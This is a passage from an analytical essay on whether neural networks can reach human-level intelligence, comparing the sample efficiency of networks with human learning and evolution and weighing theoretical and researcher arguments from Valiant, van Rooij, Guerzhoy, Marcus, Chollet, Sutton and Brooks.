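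Patel replied that evolution gives an animal a way to acquire knowledge, whereas pretraining gives a network the knowledge itself. The genome is too small to store a brain's weights, so most of them must come from growth and learning. Patel put the genome at 3 gigabytes, counting one byte per base pair. A base pair needs only two bits, so the correct figure is about 750 megabytes, which strengthens his argument.

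Karpathy thought this was a fair challenge, and answered that pretraining both fills the network with facts and builds the circuits for in-context learning and problem solving. He suspects that the facts hurt performance, because models rely on them too much and do badly on problems unlike anything on the internet. He would like to remove much of the knowledge and keep what he calls the "cognitive core".

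*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (Lee et al., 2026) supports the idea that general learning skill can be separated from knowledge of the world. Lee and colleagues first trained a network on grids of cells that changed according to hidden rules, then on ordinary text. The grids contained no facts about the world, yet the network went on to learn from text 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as one that started from random weights. Starting with the grids also helped more than starting with ten times as much web text. The improvement must have come from some general skill, perhaps working out rules from examples. The benefit was modest, though, and the network still needed the text.

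Patel also tried to measure the difference between the two ways a model takes in information. Models divide text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion tokens, so its weights have room for about 0.07 bits per token. When the same model processes an input, it uses about 320 kilobytes of temporary memory for each token, about 35 million times as much. This fits Karpathy's description of the weights as a hazy recollection and the input as working memory. But it compares storage space rather than how much the model learns. Each token comes from a list of about 128,000, so it can carry at most about 17 bits, however much memory the model uses to process it.

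Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, was more doubtful about the analogy. In Patel's *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (November 2025), he said that pretraining is meant to do what both childhood and evolution do for people, but differs from each. A 15-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of the data a model is trained on and knows much less, yet understands it more deeply. He thought evolution might also provide something that text does not, and described a man who lost his emotions through brain damage. The man remained articulate and could solve puzzles, but took hours to choose his socks. People may use inherited emotions to judge how well things are going long before they see the final result.

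Sutskever proposed using the age of a skill to tell inherited knowledge from a better method of learning. Like Moravec, he contrasted seeing and moving, which evolution had a long time to improve, with recent skills such as mathematics and programming. He argued that if people also learn the recent skills quickly and reliably, they probably have "better machine learning, period".

This is a sensible test, but a new skill can depend on old abilities. A programmer uses language, memory for sequences and an understanding of cause and effect, all of which evolution could have improved. By this test, we probably don't inherit knowledge of programming itself, but the test doesn't establish how much of our talent for learning it comes from inherited structure.

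In Patel's *We are near the end of the exponential* (February 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, placed pretraining somewhere between human evolution and human learning, and in-context learning between long-term and short-term human learning. He agreed that it is a real puzzle why models need trillions of words when people don't, but guessed that the difference would not matter in practice.

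### The shortcut through human writing

Evolution started without any examples of intelligent behaviour, but neural networks can learn from billions of them. People have spent thousands of years working out how to count, argue, farm and treat diseases, and have written much of it down. A network that learns from their writing doesn't need to repeat the evolution that produced their brains, or the cultural history that came after.

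Karpathy's work at OpenAI shows how much prior knowledge can help. He tried to train a program to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse. The program started with no knowledge and almost never did anything that earned a reward, so it had almost nothing to learn from. Developers now train such agents on top of language models, and the agents are far more competent. Computers and training methods have also improved, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining. But Karpathy blames the early failure on the lack of what pretraining now provides, and that seems right, since random key presses will hardly ever complete a useful task.

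Others think the shortcut passes on the results of human learning but not the ability to learn in the same way. Patel attributes a version of this objection to Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. A system that could learn as people do would not need specially built training exercises for spreadsheets and web browsers. In his Dwarkesh Podcast essay *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel adds that AI companies pay at least hundreds of experts to produce examples for each skill, whereas an educated person doesn't need a hundred teachers to learn another programming language.

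Amodei answers that the exercises are not meant to cover every skill one by one. GPT-1, an early language model, trained on a narrow range of fiction and did poorly on other kinds of text. GPT-2 trained on a wide range of web pages and began to generalise. As the exercises become more varied, he expects reinforcement learning to generalise in the same way. He also says that trained models are already very good at learning within a long input.

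In-context learning counts against the claim that networks receive only finished results. A model that can use an unfamiliar notation after one example has learned something that was not in its training data. But its weights have not changed, so it loses the skill once the input is gone, unless someone saves the information or retrains the model. Human writing seems to have replaced much of evolution's search for particular abilities, but less of its search for a good learner.

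### How much experience people and networks need

The widest gap in sample efficiency between people and neural networks is in language. Patel estimates that a person who hears and reads 2,000 words an hour encounters about 200 million by adulthood. The language model Qwen 3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens, roughly 180,000 times as many. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) gives a smaller gap, with a typical language model training on 1,000 to 10,000 times as many words as a child, who can acquire a language from fewer than 100 million.

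BabyLM is a yearly contest to train the best language model on about as many words as a child hears. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, report that entrants could use at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder version. Models could train on the same text repeatedly, up to a total of a billion words in the main version. Many teams ordered their material like a school curriculum, but changes to the network's design or training objective worked better.

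The organisers also found that networks trained on so little text did not reliably develop in-context learning. They cite earlier work in which the circuits behind it appeared only after training on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. At 2,000 words an hour, a person would need well over a century to hear that much.

*BabyLM Turns 4* (2026) announced the 2026 contest, in which one track required models to learn English, Dutch and Chinese. At submission, *Qwenfant* (2026) ranked first in that track, 11 points above its developers' baseline. Part of the gain came from having a large language model summarise and translate the training text. This weakens the comparison with children, because that model had itself learned from vastly more text. The result shows that models learn more per word from well-chosen text, but it does not show that a network can learn to produce such text from a child's share of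 data.

Driving is the other standard example. Patel assumes a teenager practices for 20 hours, which is 600 miles at an average of 30 miles per hour. Waymo's driverless cars have covered about 200 million miles on public roads, or 330,000 times as many. Much of that distance was ordinary business rather than practice the system needed, but Waymo also trains its software on billions of simulated miles.

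The teenager has also spent 16 years learning how objects move and what other people are likely to do. If we count all of those waking hours, about 90,000, Waymo's lead in experience falls to a factor of about 70. Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion miles with its supervised self-driving system, which still amounts to about 3,700 times the teenager's waking hours. Both companies also hold their software to a higher standard than a new driver has to meet, and the network has to fit on the car's computer.

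Video games offer a better-controlled comparison. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes an experiment in which Dubey and colleagues (2018) disguised the objects in a simple game so that players couldn't recognise things like ladders and spikes. People then took over 20 minutes to finish, up from under 2, because much of their speed had come from prior knowledge. Similar changes made little difference to a program that had started without that knowledge.

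Some programs can learn quickly from scratch. EfficientZero V2, which learns a model of the game and uses it to plan, beat the human benchmark on average across 26 Atari games after the equivalent of two hours' play on each. But people still did better than every program in the comparison on nine of the games, mostly those that require long exploration or patience. On one of them, *Private Eye*, EfficientZero V2 scored 100 points and people scored about 70,000.

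In the comments on the article, the AI researcher Steven Byrnes objects that prior experience doesn't explain the whole gap. Nobody has a general learning program that could spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then learn to drive in 30 hours. He argues that if one existed, companies would have used it. The article's author agrees that some ideas are missing but thinks such a program would also need far more computing power than a car can carry.

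### Counting evolution as part of human training

If a network's training includes everything it learns from random weights onwards, it seems fair to include evolution in a human's training. The comparison depends greatly on what one counts. The table below uses Llama 4 Scout, which trained on 40 trillion tokens, and assumes about 4 bits per token and 5 bits per word. The figures for vision come from *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, and those for computation come from Cotra's evolution anchor and Grok 4's training run.

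| What we count | Human | Network | Larger total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words heard and read | 10⁹ bits | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits | Network, by 160,000 |
| Words and the whole genome | 7 × 10⁹ bits | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits | Network, by 23,000 |
| What the eyes send the brain by age 12 | 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits | Human, by 15 |
| Computation, including evolution | 10⁴¹ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Human, by 200 trillion |

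Very little of what happened to our ancestors reached us, because all of it had to pass through the genome. Counting all the computation that went into evolution therefore makes people look far too inefficient. The network's training data is 160,000 times a person's, or 23,000 times if the whole genome is counted as part of the person's data. If Kimura's estimate of 100 million bits of accumulated selection is counted instead of the whole genome, the ratio hardly changes from 160,000.

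However, one inherited bit may help a learner far more than one bit of text. Many image-recognition networks have a built-in rule that an object looks the same wherever it appears in the picture. The rule takes a few lines of code, and without it the network would need many more examples to learn to recognize the object in each position. Similarly, a genome too small to contain many facts can still contain rules that greatly reduce how much experience a brain needs.

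Sight doesn't explain the gap in language very well, even though the eyes send the brain a lot of data. Byrnes and Patel point out that people who are blind from birth are as intelligent as anyone else, and Byrnes adds that the same is true of deafblind people.

The brain's size could explain some of it, since larger networks learn more from each example. Patel uses a formula from research on how language models improve to estimate how much. It treats the error as the sum of a fixed part, a part that shrinks as the network grows, and a part that shrinks with more data:

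error = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

Here *N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of training tokens, and the other values come from experiments. An infinitely large network would have no error from limited size, so it could reach the same total error with less data. If the original network had the best balance of size and data for the computation used to train it, the infinite network would need less data by a factor of (1 + β/α)^(1/β). With the published values, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, this is about 8.5. That is far too little to close a 23,000-fold gap, although the formula describes only one way of training and might not hold for others.

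Patel's best argument applies even if we treat pretraining as the network's evolution and don't count the data it uses. A pretrained network should then need about as few examples as an educated adult to learn its next skill, but it still needs far more when developers train the skill into its weights. In-context learning narrows this difference for tasks that fit within one input, but people can also keep improving at a job for months.

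This inefficiency may not matter much for common kinds of work. A developer can collect the data once, train one network and run any number of copies, which is how Patel thinks the companies can profit from networks that learn so inefficiently. But the data for an unfamiliar job may not exist yet. Human-level intelligence, as defined here, includes learning such a job from a few examples, and no amount of text about other jobs guarantees that ability.

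## Mathematical results on whether intelligence can be learned or evolved in feasible time

Computer scientists have tried to prove what any kind of learner could learn in a reasonable amount of time. Some have treated evolution as a kind of learning and found that a learning program could match everything it does. Others claim to have proved that nobody can make human-like AI by training it on data, at least not within the next few decades. Both arguments rely on a technical notion of "reasonable time".

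A method runs in *polynomial time* if the number of steps it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, n, such as n² or n³. Computer scientists call such methods *tractable*, meaning feasible. A method that needs 2ⁿ steps, doubling each time n grows by one, soon becomes too slow to be useful. The table shows how long a computer doing a billion steps per second would take.

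| Problem size (n) | n³ steps | 2ⁿ steps |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 millionths of a second | 1 thousandth of a second |
| 50 | 0.1 thousandths of a second | 13 days |
| 100 | 1 thousandth of a second | 40 trillion years |

With the second method, a computer a million times faster could only handle problems about 20 units larger in the same time. The distinction is a rule of thumb, since n¹⁰⁰ is also polynomial and would be far too slow in practice. But the powers that come up in natural problems are usually small.

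### Learning from examples

Suppose a panel has 20 switches and a lamp, and the lamp lights when every switch in some hidden group is on. A learner sees random switch settings and whether the lamp is lit for each. It can start by assuming that all 20 switches matter. Whenever the lamp is lit, the learner rules out every switch that is off. The group that remains always fits every example so far.

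Twenty switches can form about a million groups. A group that gives the wrong answer more than 5 percent of the time has at most a 0.95³⁷⁰ chance, or about 6 in a billion, of fitting 370 random examples. The chance that any such group fits them all is therefore below 1 percent, so a learner that picks a group fitting every example can be 99 percent sure that the group is right at least 95 percent of the time. With 40 switches there are a trillion groups, but about 630 examples are enough for the same guarantee.

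The computer scientist Leslie Valiant turned this idea into a general definition in 1984. A class of rules is learnable if some polynomial-time method will *probably* find an *approximately correct* rule from examples, whichever rule in the class is the true one. The method must be able to reach any level of confidence and accuracy short of perfection, provided that new cases come from the same source as the examples.

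### Evolution as a restricted learner

Valiant (2009), in *Evolvability*, applied the same approach to natural selection. In his model, the switches might be proteins that are present or absent in a cell, and the lamp might be whether the cell makes another protein. The *ideal function* gives the best response to each combination of switches. An organism gains a point when its response matches the ideal and loses one when it doesn't. Its performance is its average score, from −1 to 1.

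In each generation, a limited number of mutants appear. If some perform clearly better than the current version, one of them replaces it. Otherwise, one that performs about as well replaces it. A class of ideal functions is *evolvable* if this process gets close to perfect performance from any starting point, and if the population size and the numbers of generations and experiences it needs all grow only polynomially.

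Evolution is restricted because selection depends only on each mutant's overall score, while a learner can examine individual examples, as in crossing off switches. Valiant proved that the hidden-group rule can still evolve through mutations that add, remove or swap one switch, at least when all combinations of switches are equally likely. But his proof allows each mutant about (n/ε)⁶ experiences, where ε is the permitted shortfall in performance. For 20 switches and 95 percent accuracy, ε is 0.1, so the limit is 64 trillion experiences per mutant, compared with the learner's 370 examples. Evolution may need far fewer, but the figure shows how loose a polynomial limit can be.

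Other rules can't evolve in this model at all. Suppose the lamp lights when an odd number of switches in the hidden group are on. Any wrong group gives the right answer exactly half the time, even if it differs from the true group by a single switch. All wrong guesses therefore score zero, so selection can't favor one over another, and with 100 switches there are about 10³⁰ groups to try. But a learner can treat each example as an equation and find the group by algebra from little more than 100 examples. Evolution is therefore strictly weaker than learning in Valiant's model.

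In 2008, the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman showed that the evolvable classes are exactly those a learner could master if all it could do was propose rules and find out roughly how well each rule's answers correlate with the right ones, averaged over all cases.

### What can evolve can be learned

In Valiant's model of evolution, anything that can evolve in feasible time can also be learned in feasible time. The proof is that a learning program can imitate evolution by generating mutants, scoring each one on a batch of examples and keeping a better one. Each of these steps takes polynomial time. Feldman and Valiant wrote that attempts to find "some mystical extra power in evolution" had not succeeded. Valiant conjectured that even if real evolution can do more than his model allows, the extra abilities are also learnable.

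This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that evolution did something no learning program could do, but it is much less useful for forecasting. Even the 10⁴¹ FLOP in Cotra's evolution anchor could be a polynomial amount of computation. The learner also needs the same experiences as evolution, along with the right responses, and nobody has a record of what helped our ancestors survive. Valiant acknowledged that the training data for a human-level system may have to cover what evolution learned as well as what individuals learn. Human writing contains some of this information.

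The proof shows only that a simulation of evolution could be the learner, not that a neural network could be. Gradient descent has its own difficulty with the odd-number rule, because the average slope contains almost no information about the hidden group.

The model also assumes that a computer can simulate the relevant biological processes in polynomial time, and that the ideal function stays the same while the population approaches it. Valiant thinks complicated mechanisms evolve in stages, each with its own ideal function and each building on earlier stages. But he does not show that Earth offered a feasible series of stages leading to human intelligence. He aimed to explain how complex mechanisms could evolve without unlikely events, so his result doesn't apply if human intelligence required an enormous amount of luck.

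*Review of Probably Approximate Correct, by Leslie Valiant*, which discusses a later book, objects that Valiant's definition of learning naturally fits only a narrow class of problems, those of using labelled examples to sort things into categories with exact or nearly exact definitions. The objection is fair if the definition is treated as a theory of all learning. But predicting the next word comes fairly close to the required form, though a sentence often has several acceptable next words.

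### A proof that learning human-like AI is infeasible

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) reach a much more pessimistic conclusion. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to create human-like AI from examples of human behaviour. She has perfect data and can use any training method, including ones nobody has invented yet. They also grant that human thought is a kind of computation, so a suitable program exists.

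Each example pairs a situation *s*, described by up to *n* binary digits, with a behaviour that a person might show in it. *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*ₛ is the set of human-like ones in situation *s*. Dr. Ingenia has to find a program *A*, no longer than some limit *K*, for which

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*)

The first term on the right is the success rate of random guessing. The second is a small margin, which must be at least 1/*n*ᵈ for some fixed *d* once *n* is large. If 5 of 100 behaviours are human-like, *n* is 100 and *d* is 2, the program has to be right at least 5.01 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. Dr. Ingenia doesn't have to succeed every time she tries, as long as her chance of success isn't negligible.

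The proof that even this is infeasible uses a *reduction*, which shows that one problem is at least as hard as another. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a parent scheduling a family's activities and a child colouring maps so that neighbouring areas have different colours. If the parent can easily translate any scheduling problem into a map, and the coloured map back into a schedule, then a fast way to colour maps is also a fast way to make schedules, so if scheduling is hard, colouring must be hard too.

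The known hard problem in the Dr. Ingenia case is called Perfect-vs-Chance. A source produces binary strings, and each string is labelled 0 or 1. Either some short, efficient program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing, and the task is to determine which. A 2022 proof by Shuichi Hirahara implies that this is intractable.

Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast method that always worked. We could give it the strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours", run it several times, and test the resulting programs on fresh examples. If any of them clearly beat guessing, a perfect program must exist. If none did, a perfect program almost certainly doesn't exist. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. The standard belief is that no fast method exists for a large family of problems called *NP-hard*, which includes scheduling and map colouring. If that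 is right, Perfect-vs-Chance can't be solved quickly, so Dr. Ingenia's method can't exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system made in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, or even one whole capacity such as language. They call existing systems "decoys" that seem human only in undemanding tests, and expect them to be wrong in exponentially many situations. That last claim is weaker than it sounds, because a highly accurate system can also be wrong in exponentially many situations. If each situation is described by 100 binary digits, a program that is right 99 percent of the time is wrong in about 10²⁸ situations, yet it easily meets the theorem's standard.

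### Which data the proof covers

The reduction works only if Dr. Ingenia's method can handle the strings from Perfect-vs-Chance, which have nothing to do with people. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies this requirement as the central flaw. The claim is about data on human behaviour, but the proof needs a method that can learn from any data source a computer can sample efficiently. A method could work well on human behaviour and still fail on the strings.

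Human behaviour is highly structured. For example, chess players follow the rules of chess, which excludes most conceivable records of moves. The proof uses none of this structure, so the same argument could be used to prove that other tasks are infeasible too. Guerzhoy applies it to ImageNet image recognition and to the trivial task of telling bright pictures from dark ones. Machines can learn both, so the argument must contain an error.

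This also undermines the claim that the theorem gives a lower limit on the real difficulty. Perfect data makes Dr. Ingenia's task easier than a real engineer's, but having to handle arbitrary data may make it much harder.

Guerzhoy doubts a reply that a defender could make, that human behaviour includes patterns as hard to learn as any because people can carry out almost any algorithm. People need pen and paper for long calculations, and learning may become much easier if the data includes what they write down. Leaving those steps out can make the task impossible for uninteresting reasons, as when a program has to predict messages encrypted with a secret key it never sees.

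I think Guerzhoy's objection succeeds. He claims only that the theorem fails to show that learning human-like AI is infeasible, not that it is feasible. In *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), van Rooij and Guest restated the theorem without addressing his objection and wrote that the Sun would die before anyone created AGI through machine learning.

### Hard in general, solved in practice

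A proof that a problem is NP-hard concerns the worst case. It means that if P ≠ NP, as is widely believed, no fast method solves *every* example of the problem. Many examples may still be easy, including all the ones that matter in practice.

The best-known case is *satisfiability*, or SAT. The task is to decide whether the variables in a formula can each be set to true or false so that every condition in the formula holds. A typical condition is "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". There are 2ⁿ ways to set n variables, and SAT is NP-hard. Yet engineers routinely use SAT programs to check chip designs and software, sometimes with formulas of more than a million variables. These formulas have regularities that the programs exploit. The same programs can fail to solve specially constructed formulas with only a few hundred variables.

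Guerzhoy points out that SAT becomes tractable if every condition has only two parts. Suppose the conditions are "A or B" and "not B or C". If A is false, B must be true, so C must be true too. Every choice forces a chain of consequences that a computer can follow quickly. With three parts, ruling out one still leaves a choice between two, and the choices multiply.

Training a neural network is hard in the worst case. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) describes a theorem by Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest about a network with just three units, two of which feed the third. Deciding whether any weights make it classify a given set of examples correctly is *NP-complete*, meaning that the problem is NP-hard but its solutions are easy to check. Developers can still train networks with billions of weights because they don't need a method that works for every possible set of examples. They also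 use far more units than the minimum, which usually gives training many good solutions to find.

Blum and Rivest's result does support the more modest warning that the existence of suitable weights gives no general reason to expect training to find them. Researchers have to test whether it does for each task.

### Would the theorem rule out human brains?

Evolution is a useful test of these arguments because it produced human intelligence with limited computation. Cotra's estimate of 10⁴¹ FLOP is about 2¹³⁶, so even if testing a design took only one operation, a blind search could have covered only the designs that 136 bits can describe, far short of the 100 million bits in Kimura's estimate. Unless evolution was extremely lucky, it must have benefited from some structure in the problem.

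Rich and colleagues, including three people who later worked on the 2024 theorem, had already considered whether evolution can escape such limits. They studied theories in which evolution gives the brain quick rules of thumb or specialised modules, so that it never faces an intractable decision. They proved that finding a good enough set of such rules is itself NP-hard in general. Mutation and selection can't avoid this, because a random search is subject to the same limits as other computation, and adding cultural evolution doesn't help. By contrast, a brain that considers every combination of actions and picks the best would be easy to evolve, since its instructions are short, but it would be far too slow to use.

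Since people do manage to act sensibly, Rich and colleagues suggest that the world must be "friendly" in some way, tending to present tasks that brains can solve. That seems right, but Guerzhoy makes a similar point about learning. If the world's structure can make an NP-hard problem manageable for evolution, it might do the same for engineers, and the 2024 theorem gives no reason to think otherwise.

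Evolution arguably had an easier task than Dr. Ingenia, because animals only had to survive and breed, not imitate anybody. The theorem therefore doesn't contradict the existence of brains. But engineers can also reward success instead of imitation, as they do in reinforcement learning, and a machine can perform as well as people without behaving like them.

Children are a harder case for the theorem because they learn human behaviour from a limited sample of what other people say and do. Evolution helps them by providing *inductive biases*, built-in tendencies to favour some conclusions before seeing any data. But the theorem is supposed to apply to every possible learning method, whatever is built into it. If thought is computation, as van Rooij and colleagues grant, a child's brain is one such method. In that case, the theorem can't be about learning human behaviour, because children do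 learn it.

Guerzhoy identified a premise that fails for children, which is that a learner must be able to learn from every possible source of data. A child needs to learn only from the world we live in, and so does an AI system. Engineers may still lack a learner with suitable biases. Guerzhoy accepts that nobody may ever find the right biases for human-level AI, although no proof rules out finding them. Rich and colleagues guess that evolution produced a brain that configures its own ways of choosing actions. If they are right, engineers need to find a good learner, but not all the skills an adult ends up with.

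## The claim that neural networks lack an essential ingredient

Several well-known AI researchers think that engineers still lack a good enough learner, and these researchers think they know what today's neural networks are missing. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the publication Transformer, describes some who have left large AI companies to build alternatives. They are convinced that evolution gave human minds some basic element of intelligence that training on text can't recreate, but they disagree about what it is.

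Here a *missing ingredient* means a capacity that human-level intelligence requires and that more data, more computation and routine improvement of present designs would not produce. A network's mistakes don't prove that it lacks one. The smallest versions of GPT-3 could hardly add two-digit numbers, but the largest version, which had the same design, almost always added them correctly.

Critics also differ in how much they reject. Some say only that more pretraining will not be enough, while others say that no language model, or no neural network of any kind, will be enough. Only a flaw shared by all neural networks would stop them from reaching human-level intelligence, and few of the best-known critics claim there is one. Most want to build a different kind of neural network or combine neural networks with something else.

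| Proposed ingredient | What would supply it | Would the result still be a neural network? |
|---|---|---|
| Innate knowledge and explicit symbols | Structure that people build in | Partly |
| Efficient learning of new skills | A search through short programs, guided by a network | Partly |
| Learning from experience | Trial and error instead of imitation | Yes |
| Learning after release | Training that never stops changing the weights | Yes |
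| World models | A network that predicts the results of actions | Yes |

### Built-in knowledge and symbols

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in *Deep Learning* (2018) that deep learning could not reach artificial general intelligence without other techniques. He thinks people reason with something like the variables in algebra. The rule 2*x* = *x* + *x* holds for any number, including numbers nobody has tried. Similarly, if somebody tells you that a "schmister" is a sister over the age of 10 but under 21, you can immediately work out whether any of your friends has one. Marcus wrote that deep learning had no mechanism for learning from a definition like this, and worked best with thousands or even billions of examples.

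He had good evidence about the systems of the time. One program had learned to play the video game *Breakout* very well, but a similar, more efficient program failed when researchers moved the paddle to a different height. Sixteen networks that answered questions about a passage of text averaged 75 percent accuracy, which fell to 36 percent when researchers added an irrelevant sentence. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni found that networks of an older type, which read a sentence one word at a time, failed badly when they had to combine familiar parts in new ways.

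As a remedy, Lake and colleagues proposed in 2017 that machines should have the early understanding of physical objects and other minds that infants show, and should build new concepts from parts they already have.

Language models have since overcome several of these weaknesses without any built-in variables. They can use a new word after reading its definition, an example of in-context learning. In 2023, Lake and Baroni themselves reported that a standard transformer could combine parts about as systematically as people do, after practice on many small made-up languages. Marcus described the networks of 2018 correctly and qualified his headings with "thus far." He also suggested that deep learning might be approaching a wall, but GPT-3 came two years later, and different training fixed these particular failures.

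He still held this view in October 2025, when, according to R&D World, he said in a lecture that gains from scaling were fading and that models still fail on things unlike their training data. Some could not label the parts of an elephant, for example, or drew five hands when asked for three. His favourite AI system was AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of molecules. It is a good example of specialisation, but it is largely a neural network, so it does little to support his case for symbols.

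In the same article, Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, also calls current models "very jagged", yet he puts the company 70 to 80 percent of the way to AGI. He and Marcus agree that the models' abilities are uneven but disagree about whether the gaps will close.

### Skill and the speed of acquiring it

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued in 2019 that skill is a misleading measure of intelligence, because developers can produce skill with enough data or built-in knowledge. If one program reaches a certain level at chess after 100 games and another reaches the same level after 100 million, the first is far more intelligent by Chollet's definition, provided it didn't start with more knowledge of chess.

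To measure this, Chollet made a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids that follow a hidden rule, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. The rules differ so much that practising some puzzles helps little with others. Chollet thought the best approach was to search for a short program that reproduces the examples, perhaps with a neural network guiding the search.

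Language models did poorly on the original puzzles for about five years, until models trained to reason solved most of them in late 2024. Chollet accepted this as a real advance in adapting to new tasks, and said that more computation would not have got GPT-4 to this point. He also suggested that such a model might be searching through a kind of program written in ordinary language. If so, training gave the network the missing ability to search, and nobody had to add a separate search component.

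### The Bitter Lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) is the best-known argument against building in human knowledge. Sutton wrote that over 70 years, general methods that use more computation had far outperformed methods based on what people know about a problem.

The chess program that defeated the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of the game. Go programs followed the same course 20 years later, but they also learned by playing against themselves. Some entrants in a 1970s speech-recognition contest built in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. They lost to statistical methods that used less of this knowledge and more computation. In computer vision, deep learning replaced hand-designed methods for finding edges and shapes.

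Sutton sees the same sequence each time. Researchers build in what they know, which helps at first and satisfies them. Later, progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge may even get in the way. The breakthrough then comes from search or learning on a larger scale.

Researchers keep making the mistake because the price of computing doesn't fall very far during a single project. At the recent growth rate of 49 percent a year, chip performance per dollar rises by a factor of 3.3 in three years and 54 in ten years. If a simpler method could use the cheaper chips and a hand-built improvement could not, an improvement equivalent to ten times as much computation would lose its advantage in under six years.

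This counts against Marcus's remedy, but it doesn't imply that present methods are good enough. Sutton wants people to build systems that can discover things, rather than build in what people have already discovered, and somebody may still have to invent the methods that make this possible. He also treats the lesson as an observation about one period of history, and said in a 2025 interview that it need not hold for the next 70 years.

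The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* about a week after the essay appeared. He argued that neural networks still depended on human ingenuity, but in different places. People had given image-recognition networks their built-in rule about an object's position, for example, and they also chose each network's structure and prepared its training data. One network for self-driving cars mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45-mile-per-hour speed limit sign. Brooks wrote that no person would do that, because stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white, and that tens of millions of training images had not taught the network to judge colours properly.

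Brooks also objected that the computers in a self-driving car used about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain, and that chips were no longer improving at their old rate.

Brooks's image-recognition example has weakened. From 2020, researchers found that transformers, which lack most of that built-in rule, could match the older networks if they trained on enough pictures. Computing has also kept getting cheaper. But Brooks was right about the human work, since AI companies still pay large numbers of experts to prepare examples, and researchers still decide what to train and how. Sutton's lesson is mainly about the inner loop, where learning has replaced hand-written knowledge, while Brooks's reply is mainly about the outer loop, where people still do much of the searching.

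### Why Sutton rejects language models

People often cite *The Bitter Lesson* in support of ever larger language models, but Sutton thinks these models are the wrong route to intelligence. In Patel's *Richard Sutton* (September 2025), he agrees that they use massive computation, but he expects the huge amount of human knowledge they also absorb to limit them. He thinks that when the supply of text runs out, systems that can get more data from their own experience will overtake language models, which would make them the next example of the lesson.

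Sutton's deeper objection is that a language model has no goal and no way to find out whether it was right. An animal does something, sees what happens and adjusts. A language model learns what a person would say in some situation, so Sutton concludes that it can predict what people will say but not what will happen.

A network that predicts human writing also has to predict many consequences, because the writing includes replies to questions, results of experiments and the output of computer programs. But the network learns from these consequences only during training. If a later outcome differs from its prediction, its weights stay the same.

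In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) describe the alternative they expect, in which systems learn over long streams of experience, act directly on the world, get their rewards from real results, and plan in ways that need not resemble human thought. For example, someone who ate a cake would provide a better reward than an expert who only read the recipe, because a system rewarded for the expert's approval can't discover a good recipe that the expert underrates.

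Their leading example is AlphaProof, which reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people, then generated a hundred million more by trial and error, using a program that checks proofs. They also mention the Chinese company DeepSeek, which trained a language model by rewarding it for solving problems, without showing it how to solve them.

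Patel asked why developers shouldn't start with a language model and then let it learn from experience. Sutton answered that nothing rules this out in principle, but that researchers who start from human knowledge have always become attached to it and lost to those using more scalable methods. AlphaGo learned partly from human games of Go, while its successor AlphaZero started with only the rules and played better.

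Go is an unusually favourable case, however. When two beginners play each other, one of them wins, so even random play produces a reward to learn from. In most tasks, random attempts produce no reward. If a network picks each token at random from a list of 128,000, the chance of producing one particular answer of 20 tokens is about 1 in 10¹⁰². Even if billions of different answers were acceptable, the network would never receive a reward. Karpathy's early web-browsing program, which started with no knowledge, failed for this reason. A pretrained model that succeeds in 5 of 100 attempts does receive rewards it can learn from.

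Sutton also doubts that children learn by imitation. He said that infants wave their hands and try things, and that nobody shows them which muscles to move. Patel replied that nobody could work out alone how to hunt and safely prepare a seal, so people must copy their elders. Sutton accepted this but called such imitation a small addition to trial and error. He said that anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence.

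This is close to Brooks's old view that language and reasoning were easy additions to an animal that could already move around. Squirrels learn in ways that language models don't, but human-level intelligence, as defined here, consists largely of tasks squirrels can't do. Language models have become good at many of those tasks without first acquiring a squirrel's abilities.

The prediction that trial and error would take over from imitation has done well so far, but Sutton's stronger claim that a language model is a bad place to start has not. His paper with Silver is less critical of language models and describes those trained by reinforcement as early signs of the new era.

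Sutton still defends *The Bitter Lesson*, and his interviews don't support R&D World's description of him as having reversed course. Marcus has emphasised a message in which Sutton praised him for criticising language models. But Marcus thinks these models contain too little built-in structure, while Sutton thinks they depend too much on human knowledge, so their agreement that something is missing is weak evidence for either remedy.

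### Learning after release

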